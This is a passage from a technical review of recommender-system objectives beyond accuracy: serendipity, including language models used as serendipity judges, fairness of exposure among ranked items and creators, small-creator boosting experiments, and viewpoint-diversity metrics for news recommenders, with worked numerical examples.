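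An earlier survey of 475 MovieLens users, which Chen and colleagues cite, tested eight definitions of serendipity. Most were associated with broader user preferences, but none with satisfaction. There may therefore be a stronger case that serendipity aids discovery than that it pleases people. Results also differed by users' curiosity. Among the more curious Taobao users, satisfaction was significantly higher with the serendipity algorithm than with the two other personalised ones, but the differences were not significant among the less curious.

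### How systems look for serendipity

Many systems score relevance and unexpectedness separately, then combine the scores. PURS, a 2020 method, clusters a user's past items by interest and gives each candidate item a bonus for its distance from those clusters. The size of the bonus also depends on the user. Another approach moves listeners gradually over a session from songs they like towards an unfamiliar genre.

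These methods learn from logs that earlier recommendations have shaped, so they have little data on interests the user has never had a chance to show. Newer systems use large language models, which can use general knowledge to link interests that rarely appear together in the logs. *Enhancing Serendipity Recommendation System by Constructing Dynamic User Knowledge Graphs* (Yong, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system on Dewu, a Chinese shopping app with tens of millions of users.

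The Dewu system starts with a user's age, gender and searches from the past 30 days. A model first infers the broader need behind a search, then proposes other products or topics that serve it. For example, the model might infer from a search for a tent that the user wants relaxing weekends outdoors, then propose a portable coffee maker. Asking for both steps explicitly is meant to prevent obvious or unrelated suggestions. Several copies of the model compare and revise their answers to catch errors.

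This takes too long while a page loads, since the app has to respond in about a tenth of a second. So the engineers used a large model to train a smaller one, and they store each user's proposed interests in advance. When the user opens the app, a retrieval model looks for items that match a proposed interest and that the user is likely to click, because matching the interest alone had tended to produce relevant items that few people clicked.

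In live tests, the share of recommendations that were novel rose by 4.62% and the share of clicks that went to novel items rose by 4.85%, both in relative terms. Since clicks on novel items rose about as much as their exposure, users seem to have accepted the additional ones as readily as the earlier ones. Viewing time per person rose by only 0.15%, so the added novelty didn't reduce engagement. However, neither novelty nor viewing time measures whether anyone felt pleasantly surprised.

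Yong and colleagues also describe SERAL, an earlier system at Alibaba, which owns Taobao. It uses one language model to summarise each user's history as a profile and another, trained partly on human judgements, to pick serendipitous items.

### Language models as judges

Asking users about every recommendation is expensive, so researchers have tried using language models to rate serendipity instead. Kang, Zhao and Chen (2025), in *Exploring the Potential of LLMs for Serendipity Evaluation in Recommender Systems*, tested this approach on 11,383 ratings from Taobao users and 2,150 from MovieLens users. They prompted a model to act as the user, gave it the last ten items in the user's history and a recommended item, and had it rate the recommendation's serendipity from 1 to 5. They then measured the correlation between the model's ratings and the users' own, where 1 would mean perfect agreement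 and 0 no linear relationship.

| Method | Taobao | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Best older metric | 0.046 | 0.057 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 0.108 | 0.109 |
| GPT-4, five examples | 0.121 | 0.146 |
| Three models averaged, with extra data | 0.202 | 0.215 |

The older metric combines relevance, diversity, unpopularity and distance from the user's history. GPT-4's correlation was roughly twice as high, but not all weaker models beat the metric, and Llama 2 did worse on the Taobao data. Telling the model how curious the user was helped considerably on Taobao, but adding personality traits did not. *The Impacts of Item Features and User Characteristics on Users’ Perceived Serendipity* (Wang, Chen and Yang, 2020), however, had found that both personality and curiosity affect how people respond to an item's features.

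Even the best correlation is low. With a correlation of 0.2, the model's ratings account for 4% (0.2²) of the variation in users' ratings. If both sets of ratings are roughly normally distributed, the model will correctly pick the more serendipitous of two random recommendations about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A designer therefore can't rely on it to predict whether a particular item will pleasantly surprise a particular person.

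Averages over many items can still be useful. Suppose users would rate system A's recommendations 0.2 standard deviations higher than system B's. A standard test would need about 390 human ratings per system to detect this reliably. If the judge's scores reflect that gap only as well as they reflect individual ratings, the gap in its scores is 0.04 standard deviations. The test then needs 25 times as many ratings, or about 9,800 per system, which is practical because model ratings are cheap.

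But this works only if the judge's errors are unrelated to which system made the recommendation. A judge that overrates far-fetched suggestions will favour a system that makes them, and more ratings will only make the wrong answer look more certain. A designer could use such a judge to narrow twenty versions to five, then ask users about those five.

The figures of 0.202 and 0.215 may be too optimistic, because Kang and colleagues tried all combinations of models and extra data and reported the best results. The film ratings also average three questions about unexpectedness, so a judge could do well on them without predicting value. However, people answer single survey questions inconsistently, which limits how high any correlation can go. The study used GPT-4, Qwen2.5 and Llama 2, which newer models have long overtaken. A better model might score higher, but ten past items rarely show what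 someone has already heard about from friends or what they need today.

Tokutake and colleagues had similar difficulties with a judge based on GPT-4o-mini. Their best prompt made the model assess relevance and unexpectedness before serendipity. With that prompt, the model sorted film recommendations into serendipitous, neutral and not serendipitous with 47% accuracy. Always answering "not serendipitous" would have been 62% accurate, because 1,343 of the 2,150 ratings in the same data were in that group.

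They nevertheless used this judge to compare four serendipity-oriented systems with two ordinary ones. None of the four, which included PURS, consistently came out ahead, and on one film dataset an ordinary system had the largest share of serendipitous recommendations. This is a reason to doubt claims of serendipity based on a system's own metrics, but the judge is too inaccurate to establish that the ordinary systems are as good.

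### Whether a system can plan a surprise

Some scholars object that designing for serendipity is self-defeating because serendipity depends on chance. Smets (2025) replies in *Intended, afforded, and experienced serendipity* by separating three senses of the word. Intended serendipity is the designer's aim, such as helping people broaden their taste. Afforded serendipity is what the system makes possible through its algorithm and interface. Experienced serendipity is what happens to the user, which no designer can guarantee.

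On this view, designers can plan for serendipity and users can still be surprised, just as a guest can be surprised by a party that the hosts spent weeks preparing. However, designers can only create favourable conditions for it. *RecField* (2026), for example, places recommendations within a spatial arrangement of films, where people may come across them while exploring.

The offline formula and Dewu's novelty figures concern the opportunities for serendipity that a system offers, while the Taobao survey and the Serendiptionnaire concern what users experience. Increasing those opportunities does not necessarily improve users' experience, as the unexpected but unsatisfying bestsellers on Taobao illustrate.

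Smets's reply resolves the logical objection, but a practical one remains. Users learn how a system behaves, so a regular slot for surprises may stop surprising them. One Spotify user told Binst and Smets that if he spends enough time on the service, he expects to find things he didn't know about. For a related reason, Binst and Smets dropped the requirement that an encounter be unintentional, since people who open a music discovery app are looking for discoveries. A particular song can still surprise someone who expects surprises, but the effect may fade with familiarity. Each person in the Taobao survey answered questions about one recommendation on one occasion, so the survey could not detect such fading. To detect it, a designer would have to question the same users repeatedly over several weeks.

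## Sharing exposure fairly among items and creators

Diversity, calibration and serendipity are meant to serve the person reading the list. The list also affects the people whose work or profiles it ranks. A low rank may leave a musician with no earnings or a job applicant without an interview. Exposure objectives concern how a system divides users' attention among the people it ranks.

### How a small gap in relevance becomes a large gap in attention

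An item's exposure is the attention it can expect from its positions:

exposure(i) = Σ<sub>j</sub> P<sub>ij</sub> v<sub>j</sub>

Here P<sub>ij</sub> is the probability that the system puts item i at rank j, and v<sub>j</sub> is the attention that rank j receives. If the system always shows the same ranking, an item's exposure is the attention its rank receives.

Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, give the example of a website that ranks six applicants for a software job, three men and three women. An applicant's relevance is the share of employers who would find them suitable. Sorting by relevance puts the men on top. With the usual logarithmic discount, v<sub>j</sub> = 1/log<sub>2</sub>(1 + j), the result is:

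| Rank | Group | Relevance | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Men | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Men | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| 3 | Men | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 4 | Women | 0.79 | 0.43 |
| 5 | Women | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| 6 | Women | 0.77 | 0.36 |

The men's average relevance is 0.81 and the women's is 0.78, while their average exposures are 0.71 and 0.39. The women's relevance is less than 4% lower on average, but their exposure is 45% lower. The exposure gap arises because attention drops steeply from one rank to the next, so more accurate predictions would not help.

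### What counts as a fair share

The simplest criterion, often called demographic parity, is that groups should have equal average exposure. Tossing a coin between a men-first and a women-first ranking achieves this, giving each group an average of 0.55. Employers lose very little, since the sum of relevance times exposure (DCG before normalisation) falls by 0.5%, or by 0.4% with the best solution that Singh and Joachims found. But the criterion ignores relevance. If the women's scores were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, it would still require equal exposure, and the loss would be about 21%.

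Exposure can instead be proportional to merit, usually measured by relevance. The men's average relevance is 1.04 times the women's, so their average exposure should also be 1.04 times as high. Showing the men first 53% of the time and the women first otherwise achieves this, with average exposures of 0.56 for the men and 0.54 for the women. Sometimes no ranking can satisfy the criterion. If the women's average relevance were 0.02, the men should get 40 times as much exposure, but even always showing the men first gives them only 1.8 times as much.

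Proportionality also needs a justification. Saito and Joachims (2022), in *Fair Ranking as Fair Division*, point out that nobody has given a principled reason why exposure should be proportional to relevance rather than, say, to its square. Diaz, Mitra and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure*, propose a principle of equal expected exposure that avoids choosing a ratio. For any given request, equally relevant items should receive the same exposure on average, and more relevant items should still rank above less relevant ones.

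### Why a single ranking cannot be fair

Suppose that two films are equally relevant and that each rank gets half the attention of the one above. Any fixed ranking gives one film an exposure of 1 and the other 0.5. Choosing their order at random gives each an expected exposure of 0.75, which is the target. Diaz and colleagues measure unfairness by adding up the squared differences from the target, so the fixed ranking scores 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.125 and the random one scores 0. Both would get a perfect score on an ordinary accuracy metric.

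Real relevance scores are rarely tied, so a designer has to decide how much to shuffle items with different scores. Diaz and colleagues draw the top item with a probability proportional to its score raised to a power α, remove it, and repeat for the next place. With scores of 0.8 and 0.4, the better item comes first 67% of the time at α = 1 and 94% of the time at α = 4. On search and film data, this kept more relevance than random swaps at every level of inequality in exposure. Evaluation also has to use several rankings, since a single list doesn't show the distribution it was drawn from. *Overview of the TREC 2020 Fair Ranking Track* (2021) describes a shared test of search systems that required several rankings for each query and measured authors' expected exposure across them.

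Another approach, from *Equity of Attention* (Biega, Gummadi and Weikum, 2018), is to require each item's total attention over a series of rankings to be proportional to its total relevance. A system can then make up for a low position in one ranking with a high position in a later one. Suppose apartments A, B and C deserve 50%, 30% and 20% of the attention, and users look only at the top result. If the system always puts the apartment furthest below its deserved share first, the top results for ten requests could be A, B, C, A, A, B, A, C, B, A. Apartment A comes first five times, B three times and C twice, matching the shares they deserve.

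The drawback is that some users see a much less relevant apartment first. Biega and colleagues therefore set a minimum quality for each ranking, relative to the original, and use integer programming to find the ordering that brings attention closest to what each item deserves. Apartments A and B could each take the top place with a minimum of 50%, but only A could with a minimum of 80%, and C could not in either case.

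In a simulation of about 20,000 rankings of Airbnb listings in each of three cities, with guests' ratings as relevance, unfairness grew steadily when listings were sorted by rating. Rotating the listings without a quality limit kept unfairness from building up. The early reshuffling did not reduce ranking quality because many of the top listings had tied ratings. Rotation took longer to even out exposure on a question-and-answer site where each author appeared in only a few rankings, so a small creator there could wait a long time for a fair share.

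### Finding the best fair ranking

Singh and Joachims instead work out the probabilities for a single request in advance, which takes four steps:

1. Estimate each item's relevance u<sub>i</sub> and each rank's attention v<sub>j</sub>, and write the fairness criterion as a linear equation in the probabilities P<sub>ij</sub>. For equal group exposure, the equation sets the men's average exposure minus the women's to zero.
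2. Use linear programming to find the probabilities that satisfy this equation and maximise Σ u<sub>i</sub> P<sub>ij</sub> v<sub>j</sub>, the expected value to users. The probabilities for each item must add up to 1, and so must those for each rank.
3. Break the table of probabilities down into ordinary rankings with weights that add up to 1. The Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem guarantees that this is possible. Six items need at most 26 rankings, and the job example needed two or three, depending on the criterion.
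4. Pick one of these rankings at random, using the weights as probabilities, and show it to the user.

Shivaswamy's exact calibration method uses the same technique. Singh and Joachims suggest giving a user who repeats a query the same ranking each time, so that the results stay consistent. The guarantee holds only on average, so an applicant could still be ranked low in the few searches that matter to them. Tracking the exposure each applicant has received, as Biega and colleagues do, corrects for this, but only if the applicant appears in enough later rankings.

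A system can also aim for exposure shares that are not based on merit. *Producer-Fairness in Sequential Bundle Recommendation* (2025) sets a target share of exposure for each group of producers and counts a series of recommendations as fair if the actual shares are within a tolerance of the targets. The targets can represent paid promotion, so meeting them is evidence of fairness only if the targets themselves are fair.

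### Spreading attention across the catalogue

Aggregate diversity is how widely recommendations are spread over the catalogue across all users. The simplest measure is the number of different items that the system recommends to anyone. The Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality, also takes account of how evenly exposure is divided:

G = Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>j</sub> |e<sub>i</sub> − e<sub>j</sub>| / (2n²ē)

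Here e<sub>i</sub> is the exposure of item i, n is the number of items and ē is their average exposure. The coefficient is 0 when all items have equal exposure and close to 1 when one item in a large catalogue has all the exposure. If four creators have 70, 10, 10 and 10 views, the coefficient is 0.45.

Neither measure depends on merit. If the first creator's videos are seven times as relevant as each of the others', the 70:10:10:10 split is proportional to relevance, yet the Gini coefficient counts it as unequal. A system that recommended items at random would have a coefficient near 0. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) illustrates the practical danger using a platform with a popular creator, a niche creator valued highly by a small group of users, and a creator whose work nobody wants. Ranking by relevance gives the niche creator only 5% of the exposure, so they are likely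 to leave. Guaranteeing every creator a minimum amount of exposure keeps the niche creator on the platform but also forces users to see the unwanted work.

Some measures do not capture how unequal exposure is. Felfernig, Garber and colleagues (2025), in *Sustainability Evaluation Metrics for Recommender Systems*, propose dividing the average difference between two producers' exposure by the largest difference. The 70:10:10:10 split scores 30/60 = 0.5, but so does a nearly equal split of 28:24:24:24 (2/4 = 0.5), which has a Gini coefficient of only 0.03.

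Variety within each list tells us little about the spread across users. Imagine a catalogue of 1,000 films, with 100 in each of ten genres, and 100 users who each get ten recommendations:

| | Everyone gets the same ten films, one per genre | Each user gets ten films from one genre, and no film goes to two users |
|---|---|---|
| Intra-list diversity by genre | 1 | 0 |
| Films that anyone sees | 10 | 1,000 |
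| Gini coefficient, ignoring rank | 0.99 | 0 |

In the first system, every list is as varied as possible, but 990 films get no exposure. In the second, every film reaches a viewer, but each viewer sees only one genre. Spotify saw a milder version of this divergence in a podcast experiment. *Joint Multisided Exposure Fairness for Recommendation* (2022) arranges exposure in a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. In this table, intra-list diversity compares the items within a row, while aggregate diversity depends on the column totals.

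### Objections to merit-based exposure

Estimates of merit can carry past bias into the new ranking. In the job example, Singh and Joachims note that the women's scores could be 0.03 lower because 3% of employers are biased against them. Exposure in proportion to relevance would then pass on that prejudice but no longer magnify it. Statistical corrections for position bias address the advantage an item gets from its rank, not prejudice among the people who click. Biega and colleagues suggest equal attention regardless of relevance if designers suspect bias they can't correct. This is reasonable for applicants whom employers have already screened, but it makes rankings much less useful where quality really differs.

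Giving new items a fair trial could stop some bias from building up. In *The Order of Recommendation Matters*, Jaoua, Pagan and colleagues (2025) simulated a system that tests new creators through ordered pairwise comparisons. The system made outcomes much fairer while keeping users satisfied. In tests based on film ratings, however, it helped less when the platform's history was already more biased, so the method works best on a young platform.

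Attention models are also partly guesswork. With the logarithmic discount, the women in the job example get 45% less exposure than the men. If each rank instead gets half the attention of the one above, they get 88% less. The eye-tracking study of film rows showed that layout matters too. *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) describes evidence that visually prominent items attract more attention than their rank predicts, and proposes making a system less likely to show rankings whose exposure it can't estimate. A platform can also measure attention by experimentally changing items' positions. Some remedies hardly depend on the model. For example, tossing a coin between the men-first and women-first rankings equalises the groups' exposure under any model in which attention depends only on rank.

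A group can receive its fair share of exposure while some of its members are neglected. In the 53:47 mix that makes the groups' exposure proportional to merit, the top man has an exposure of 0.73 and the third man 0.43. The top man gets 70% more exposure for being 2.5% more relevant, which is the same kind of disparity that the criterion was meant to remove between groups. The linear program can treat each person as a group of one, but this adds many more constraints and usually leads to a greater loss for users. If a platform instead adds up relevance by company rather than by product, large companies are due more exposure. Biega and colleagues regard whether that is fair as a policy question.

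### Exposure that brings no benefit

Creators want readers, sales or interviews, and exposure to people with no interest in their work brings none of these. A job site could give men and women equal exposure but show the men to employers with well-paid jobs and the women to employers with badly paid ones.

Saito and Joachims show that an exposure-fair ranking can even leave an item worse off than chance would. Two users each see only the top result. Item 1 has a relevance of 0.8 to the first user and 0.5 to the second, and item 2 has 0.3 and 0.4. The items' total relevance is 1.3 and 0.7, so those are also their fair shares of the two top places. The best way for the system to meet these shares is to give item 1 the first user's top place every time and the second user's 30% of the time. An item's impact is its exposure to each user times its relevance to that user:

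| Method | Impact of item 1 | Impact of item 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort by relevance | 1.30 | 0 | 1.30 |
| Exposure in proportion to merit | 0.95 | 0.28 | 1.23 |
| Random order | 0.65 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| Highest product of impacts | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.20 |

Item 2 gets its full share of exposure, but all of it comes from one user, and its impact of 0.28 is lower than the 0.35 it would get from a random order.

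Saito and Joachims therefore propose two criteria from the theory of fair division. No item should do worse than under a random order, and no item should be able to gain impact by taking another item's places (envy-freeness). Item 2 would have an impact of 0.3 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.42 in item 1's places, so the exposure-fair ranking fails both tests. Saito and Joachims instead maximise the product of the items' impacts, known as Nash social welfare. The product is zero if any item has no impact, so the method gives every item some. In the example, it gives each item one user and meets both criteria.

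These guarantees are exact when users see only the top result. For longer lists they are approximate and require each item to have several close substitutes. In simulations with 100 users, 50 items and very strong popularity bias, about 40% of items had at least 10% less impact under exposure-based fairness than under a random order. Maximising the product avoided such losses but reduced the value to users. A version that gives more weight to higher-merit items cut envy by over 40% compared with exposure-based fairness and reduced the value to users by about 4% at most.

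Clicks can't simply replace exposure in the proportional rule for individuals. If clicks equal exposure times relevance, making each person's clicks proportional to their relevance gives everyone the same exposure, whatever their merit. The product method avoids this problem, but it still relies on predicted relevance, so past bias can affect it too. Unless the platform has data on sales or earnings, relevance is only a stand-in for income.

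### What happens when platforms give small creators more exposure

Field experiments have mostly tested whether small creators post more when they get more attention, rather than whether exposure meets a fairness criterion. *Creator-Side Recommender System* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system on Kwai, a short-video app with over 100 million users, that found 200 suitable viewers for each new video instead of finding videos for each viewer. It favoured viewers who were likely to like or comment, because creators see likes and comments but not watch time. It chose viewers who were predicted to open the app the next day, assigned each at most about ten videos, and used 2% of all exposure.

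In an ordinary test, a boosted video could also reach the control group. The Kwai team therefore split both creators and viewers, so each group of viewers saw only its own group's creators. By the end of a 21-day test, 2.9% more creators were posting each day than under the old system, which already favoured new videos with few views. Viewing time and the number of daily users did not fall. More videos also reached 1,000 and 10,000 views, beyond the initial 200, so the early audience seems to have helped the ordinary recommender find more viewers for them.

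The split reduces engagement because everyone in the test has fewer creators to choose from. *The Price of Isolation* (2026) shows that, on average, this loss is proportionally the same for creators as for viewers. If Kwai's groups were the same size, the comparison between them is still fair, but the gain might be different on the whole platform.

Larger boosts may have diminishing returns. Hu, Huang and Zhang, in *Viewer Traffic Allocation for Small Creator Development*, analysed two experiments that a large Asian video platform ran in 2022 on creators with fewer than 1,000 followers, about 99% of its total. In a two-week test with over 480,000 creators in each group, boosted creators got 266% more exposure than the control group but posted only 5.9% more videos, according to CUHK Business School. Quality did not fall, and boosted creators gained new followers much faster. The effects were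 stronger for creators who were already more popular, so a boost could widen the gaps among small creators. Both groups also competed for the same viewers, so boosted videos may have displaced those of the control group, which would exaggerate the difference.

The other experiment measured how small creators' videos affect watch time. Removing half of these videos from some viewers' candidate sets raised those viewers' average watch time by 0.33%. Very active viewers, who account for 42% of watch time, responded significantly differently from the rest. Hu and colleagues report that these viewers watched less, but their figures imply a fall of only about 0.1%, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

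Another experiment found that viewers prefer established creators. In *The Impact of Recommender Systems on Content Consumption and Production*, researchers stopped a large video platform from recommending some of its most popular creators to a random group of users. These users watched 1.34% less but uploaded 2.71% more videos. Kwai may have avoided a drop in viewing because it moved only a little exposure and matched each video to likely fans.

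In the theoretical model of *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026), a platform that can pay creators relies less on rewarding them by showing their work to viewers who don't want it. *Incentivizing High Quality Entrants When Creators Are Strategic* (2025) models a combination of guaranteed early exposure, a performance threshold for further promotion and a small payment. The guarantee reaches newcomers who have no audience yet, which calibrating for popularity does not, and the threshold limits how long users are shown work that nobody wants.

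## Measuring the range of viewpoints in news recommendations

News rankings affect public debate as well as readers and publishers, and varying the topics does little for that debate. If a reader gets ten articles on ten subjects and every article takes the government's side, the list has the highest possible intra-list diversity by topic but only one political outlook. Ten articles on a single tax reform would score 0 by topic, even if they covered every position in the debate.

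Measuring distance by viewpoint instead of topic solves only part of the problem, because intra-list diversity still compares the articles only with each other. As Vrijenhoek (2024) points out in *RADio-*, people may want a list to reflect society, counter an existing bias or show the reader something new, and each of these can be judged only against something outside the list. A measure of normative diversity therefore compares the list with a standard derived from a stated democratic aim.

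### Four ideas of what citizens need

Helberger (2019), in *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders*, set out several such aims, each based on a theory of democracy. Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues (2020), in *Recommenders with a mission*, worked out what four of these theories would require of a recommender:

- Under the liberal model, people know best what they need. The recommender matches each reader's interests and preferred style, and a diet of cat videos and celebrity news is acceptable if the reader wants it. It should still tell people about prominent issues, especially at election time.
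- Under the participatory model, citizens have a duty to take part in politics. Readers may get different articles, but on the same important topics and at a level of difficulty that suits them. Viewpoints appear in proportion to their prevalence in society.
- Under the deliberative model, citizens reason together towards agreement. The recommender gives competing views equal space and favours an impartial tone.
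- Under the critical model, news should challenge inequalities of power. The recommender promotes marginalised voices and makes room for emotional and provocative writing.

These requirements conflict. For example, a reader might follow only football in a week when parliament is debating pensions. A liberal recommender can fill most of the list with football. A participatory one shows this reader the pensions story because everyone else is getting it, and gives the largest parties the most prominence. A deliberative one gives a small party's plan as much space as the government's. A critical one might lead with an angry account by cleaners who cannot afford to retire. No single list can do all of this, so "more diverse" has no meaning until someone has chosen one of these models. Recommenders that only predict clicks come closest to the liberal model, usually without anyone having chosen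 it.

### Five metrics and one formula

To make the models measurable, Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues defined five metrics:

- Calibration is the match with the user's reading history, here in difficulty as well as topic.
- Fragmentation is how little the news stories shown to different users overlap. All articles about the same event count as one story.
- Activation is the emotional intensity of the articles, on the theory that feelings such as anger and hope move people to act.
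- Representation is the balance of opinions in the list.
- Alternative voices is the presence of people from minority or marginalised groups.

The five original formulas were hard to compare. Calibration ranged from 0 to infinity and activation from −1 to 1, and only fragmentation accounted for the order of the list. *RADio* (Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues, 2022) replaced all five with one formula. A longer version, RADio\* (2024), adds proofs and tests of the design choices.

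The formula compares two distributions. One is the mix in the recommended list, where an article at rank r has a weight of 1/r:

Q(x) = (sum of the weights of articles in category x) / (sum of all weights)

The other, P(x), is the mix in whatever the metric uses for comparison. This is the user's reading history for calibration, another user's list for fragmentation and the pool of available articles for the other three. If M is the average of P and Q, the score is the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

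score = √( ½ Σ P(x) log<sub>2</sub>(P(x)/M(x)) + ½ Σ Q(x) log<sub>2</sub>(Q(x)/M(x)) )

It is 0 when the two mixes are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. The models call for these scores:

| Metric | Liberal | Participatory | Deliberative | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration, topic | Low | High | – | – |
| Calibration, difficulty | Low | Low | – | – |
| Fragmentation | High | Low | Low | – |
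| Activation | – | Medium | Low | High |
| Representation | – | In proportion to the pool | Equal | Inverse of the pool |
| Alternative voices | – | Medium | – | High |

In this table, "high" means a large divergence, so high topic calibration means that the recommendations match the user's interests poorly. In the 2020 version, "high" calibration meant a close match, so a designer who confused the two versions would build the opposite of what they intended.

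### The same five articles against three targets

Suppose that 60% of the available articles put the government's view, 30% the opposition's and 10% a minor party's. A recommender picks three government articles, one opposition article and one minor-party article. It could show them in either of two orders:

- Order A: government, opposition, government, minor party, government
- Order B: minor party, opposition, government, government, government

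The weights for the five ranks are 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.25 and 0.2, which add up to 2.28. In order A, the government's share is (1 + 0.33 + 0.2) / 2.28 = 67%, the opposition's is 0.5 / 2.28 = 22% and the minor party's is 0.25 / 2.28 = 11%. In order B, the shares are 34%, 22% and 44%.

The participatory target is the pool's own mix, 60:30:10. The deliberative target gives each view a third. For the critical target, one way to invert the pool is to make each view's share proportional to one divided by its share of the pool, which gives 11:22:67. The divergence from each target is:

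| Target | Order A | Order B |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the pool | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Equal | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Inverse of the pool | 0.57 | 0.25 |

Order A is close to ideal under the participatory model, while order B is much better under the other two. Both orders contain the same articles, so they would get identical scores without rank weights.

The critical model needs its own target because a list can diverge from the pool in any direction. A list of five government articles would diverge from the pool by 0.49, more than order B does, even though it excludes everyone else. *Recommenders with a mission* therefore inverts the pool's mix and measures divergence from the inverted mix, where lower is better.

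RADio's score for alternative voices doesn't show whether a list overrepresents or underrepresents minorities. If minorities account for 20% of the people mentioned in the pool, a list that mentions none of them scores 0.33, and so does a list in which they make up 57%. The 2020 formula, which divides the list's ratio of minority to majority presence by the pool's, would give 0 for the first list and 5.3 for the second. Activation has the same problem. A low score means the list is as emotional as the pool, so a tabloid could meet the deliberative target with a list of furious articles. Anyone using the unified formula should also report the plain shares, which show the direction of the difference.

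Like entropy, the formula treats all categories as equally different, so replacing a left-wing party with its closest ally can change the score as much as replacing it with a far-right party.

The 2020 paper allows the balance to hold only across all recommendations together, not in each list. When Vrijenhoek and colleagues included a user's earlier lists in the calculation, divergence on topic calibration fell. An outlet therefore has to decide whether its target applies to each visit or to a longer period, such as a month.

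### What someone has to label first

Click logs may record an article's topic, but they rarely record whose views it contains. Vrijenhoek and colleagues tested RADio on six weeks of MSN News records from 2019, and used software to add the missing labels. A readability formula estimated each article's difficulty. A clustering program grouped articles into stories if they had similar wording and were published within three days of each other. A sentiment tool scored each article's tone, and the researchers used the score's absolute value to measure activation.

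To measure representation, another program found the names of people and organisations and looked them up in Wikidata, a public database, to identify politicians and parties. This measures who appears in an article rather than what it argues, so an article attacking a party counts towards that party's share. To measure alternative voices, the researchers counted anyone without a Wikipedia page as a minority voice, so an unknown white businessman would count as one but Barack Obama would not. They call this rule largely oversimplified.

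A failed name lookup can distort two metrics. Vrijenhoek notes that a politician might go unidentified if an article uses a name variant such as "President Obama". He would then be left out of the representation metric, and the Wikipedia rule could count him as an alternative voice.

The effect of such errors depends on the target. Suppose a program recognises every article with the government's view but misses half of those with the opposition's. A list with five of each appears to be split 67:33, and its divergence from an equal target is 0.14 instead of 0. A list with twice as many opposition articles as government ones appears balanced. If the target is the pool's mix and the program makes the same errors there, the errors cancel out when the list and pool have the same true mix. This fails if the recommender favours articles that are harder to label, such as short ones that give only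 surnames.

Vrijenhoek and colleagues had no hand-labelled articles to check their labels against. On topic calibration, which needed only the publisher's own categories, four neural recommenders scored 0.57 to 0.58 and a random selection scored 0.66. On representation, the four also scored close together, at 0.12 to 0.14, but poor labels may have hidden differences in how they treated parties. The random selection diverged most on all five metrics, so a designer who wanted only high divergence would choose it for a section offering "a different perspective", a conclusion the researchers reject.

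Vrijenhoek recommends simple labelling methods that an organisation fully understands, and warns against off-the-shelf language models because they are opaque. Simple methods are easier to criticise, but they aren't necessarily more accurate. An outlet can test either kind against its editors' own labels for a few hundred articles.

### Varying the frame

Some researchers label frames instead of parties. A frame is the angle from which an article presents its subject. For example, one article may treat immigration mainly as a matter of jobs and another as one of crime or fairness. In *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations*, Dattawad, Daffara and Ceron (2025) used click records from the Brazilian publisher Globo (65,305 articles) and the Danish newspaper Ekstra Bladet (20,738 articles) to test a recommender that varies frames.

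A classifier first assigned each article one of 15 frames. The system then ranked articles by

relevance + λ × similarity to the frames in the user's history

with both terms on the same scale. Here λ runs from −1 to 1, and negative values favour unfamiliar frames. The researchers measured accuracy and two kinds of divergence in the frames:

| Data | λ | nDCG, top 10 | Divergence from user's history | Divergence from whole dataset |
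|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | −1 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Brazil | −0.4 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Brazil | 0 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Brazil | 1 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| Denmark | −1 | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Denmark | −0.4 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Denmark | 0 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Denmark | 1 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.74 |

In Brazil, a λ of −0.4 achieved about 70% of the possible increase in unfamiliar frames with about a sixth of the loss in accuracy. The effect was smaller in Denmark, where readers had already seen 11.8 of the frames on average, compared with 3.8 in Brazil. At λ = −1, the system showed each reader an average of 1.8 unfamiliar frames in Brazil and 0.2 in Denmark.

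Dattawad and colleagues mostly treat higher divergence from the dataset as greater diversity, though they acknowledge that this depends on the aim. This interpretation is risky because, in the Danish results, divergence was highest at λ = 1, the setting that favours frames the reader already knows.

The labels are a larger concern. The classifier's F1 score (where 1 is perfect) was 0.68 on the American news it was trained for but only 0.48 on Portuguese articles, where it did especially badly on the morality, fairness and quality of life frames. Those three frames account for 40% of the labels in the Brazilian data and 53% in the Danish data, while the "political" frame accounts for less than 1% in each. Some of the apparent variety may therefore be misclassification, and Dattawad and colleagues advise caution about the differences in divergence.

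Even perfect frame labels would not identify an article's position. "Immigrants take jobs" and "immigrants fill jobs nobody wants" express opposing views but share an economic frame. Varying frames also changed the topics, because some frames are more common in certain news categories. A reader who wanted other angles on pensions might get an article on crime instead. Dattawad and colleagues suggest adding a separate term to the ranking score to keep the topic the same.

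Re-ranking can only use articles already in the candidate set, so *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025) applies frames earlier, when the system selects candidates. It evaluates those candidates with the RADio metrics, without rank weights.

### Building lists to a target

The toolkit Informfully Recommenders, from Heitz and colleagues, lets editors specify the mix they want, such as 50 mentions each for parties A and B. It labels articles by party, sentiment, difficulty and story, in English, German, Danish and Portuguese. By default, the target is for 15% of the list to be articles that mention governing parties, 15% opposition parties, 15% both, 15% other parties and 40% no parties.

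The toolkit includes an algorithm from *D-RDW* (2025), which finds candidates by following links between readers and the articles they clicked, then selects articles that fit the target. On the Ekstra Bladet data, its 20-article lists matched the target balance between party groups. It ranked a clicked article above an unclicked one 55% of the time, about the same as three neural recommenders and slightly above the 50% expected by chance. A second algorithm in the toolkit, designed for the participatory model, gives all readers articles on the same key issues. Its fragmentation was 0.42, compared with 0.61 to 0.63 for the neural recommenders.

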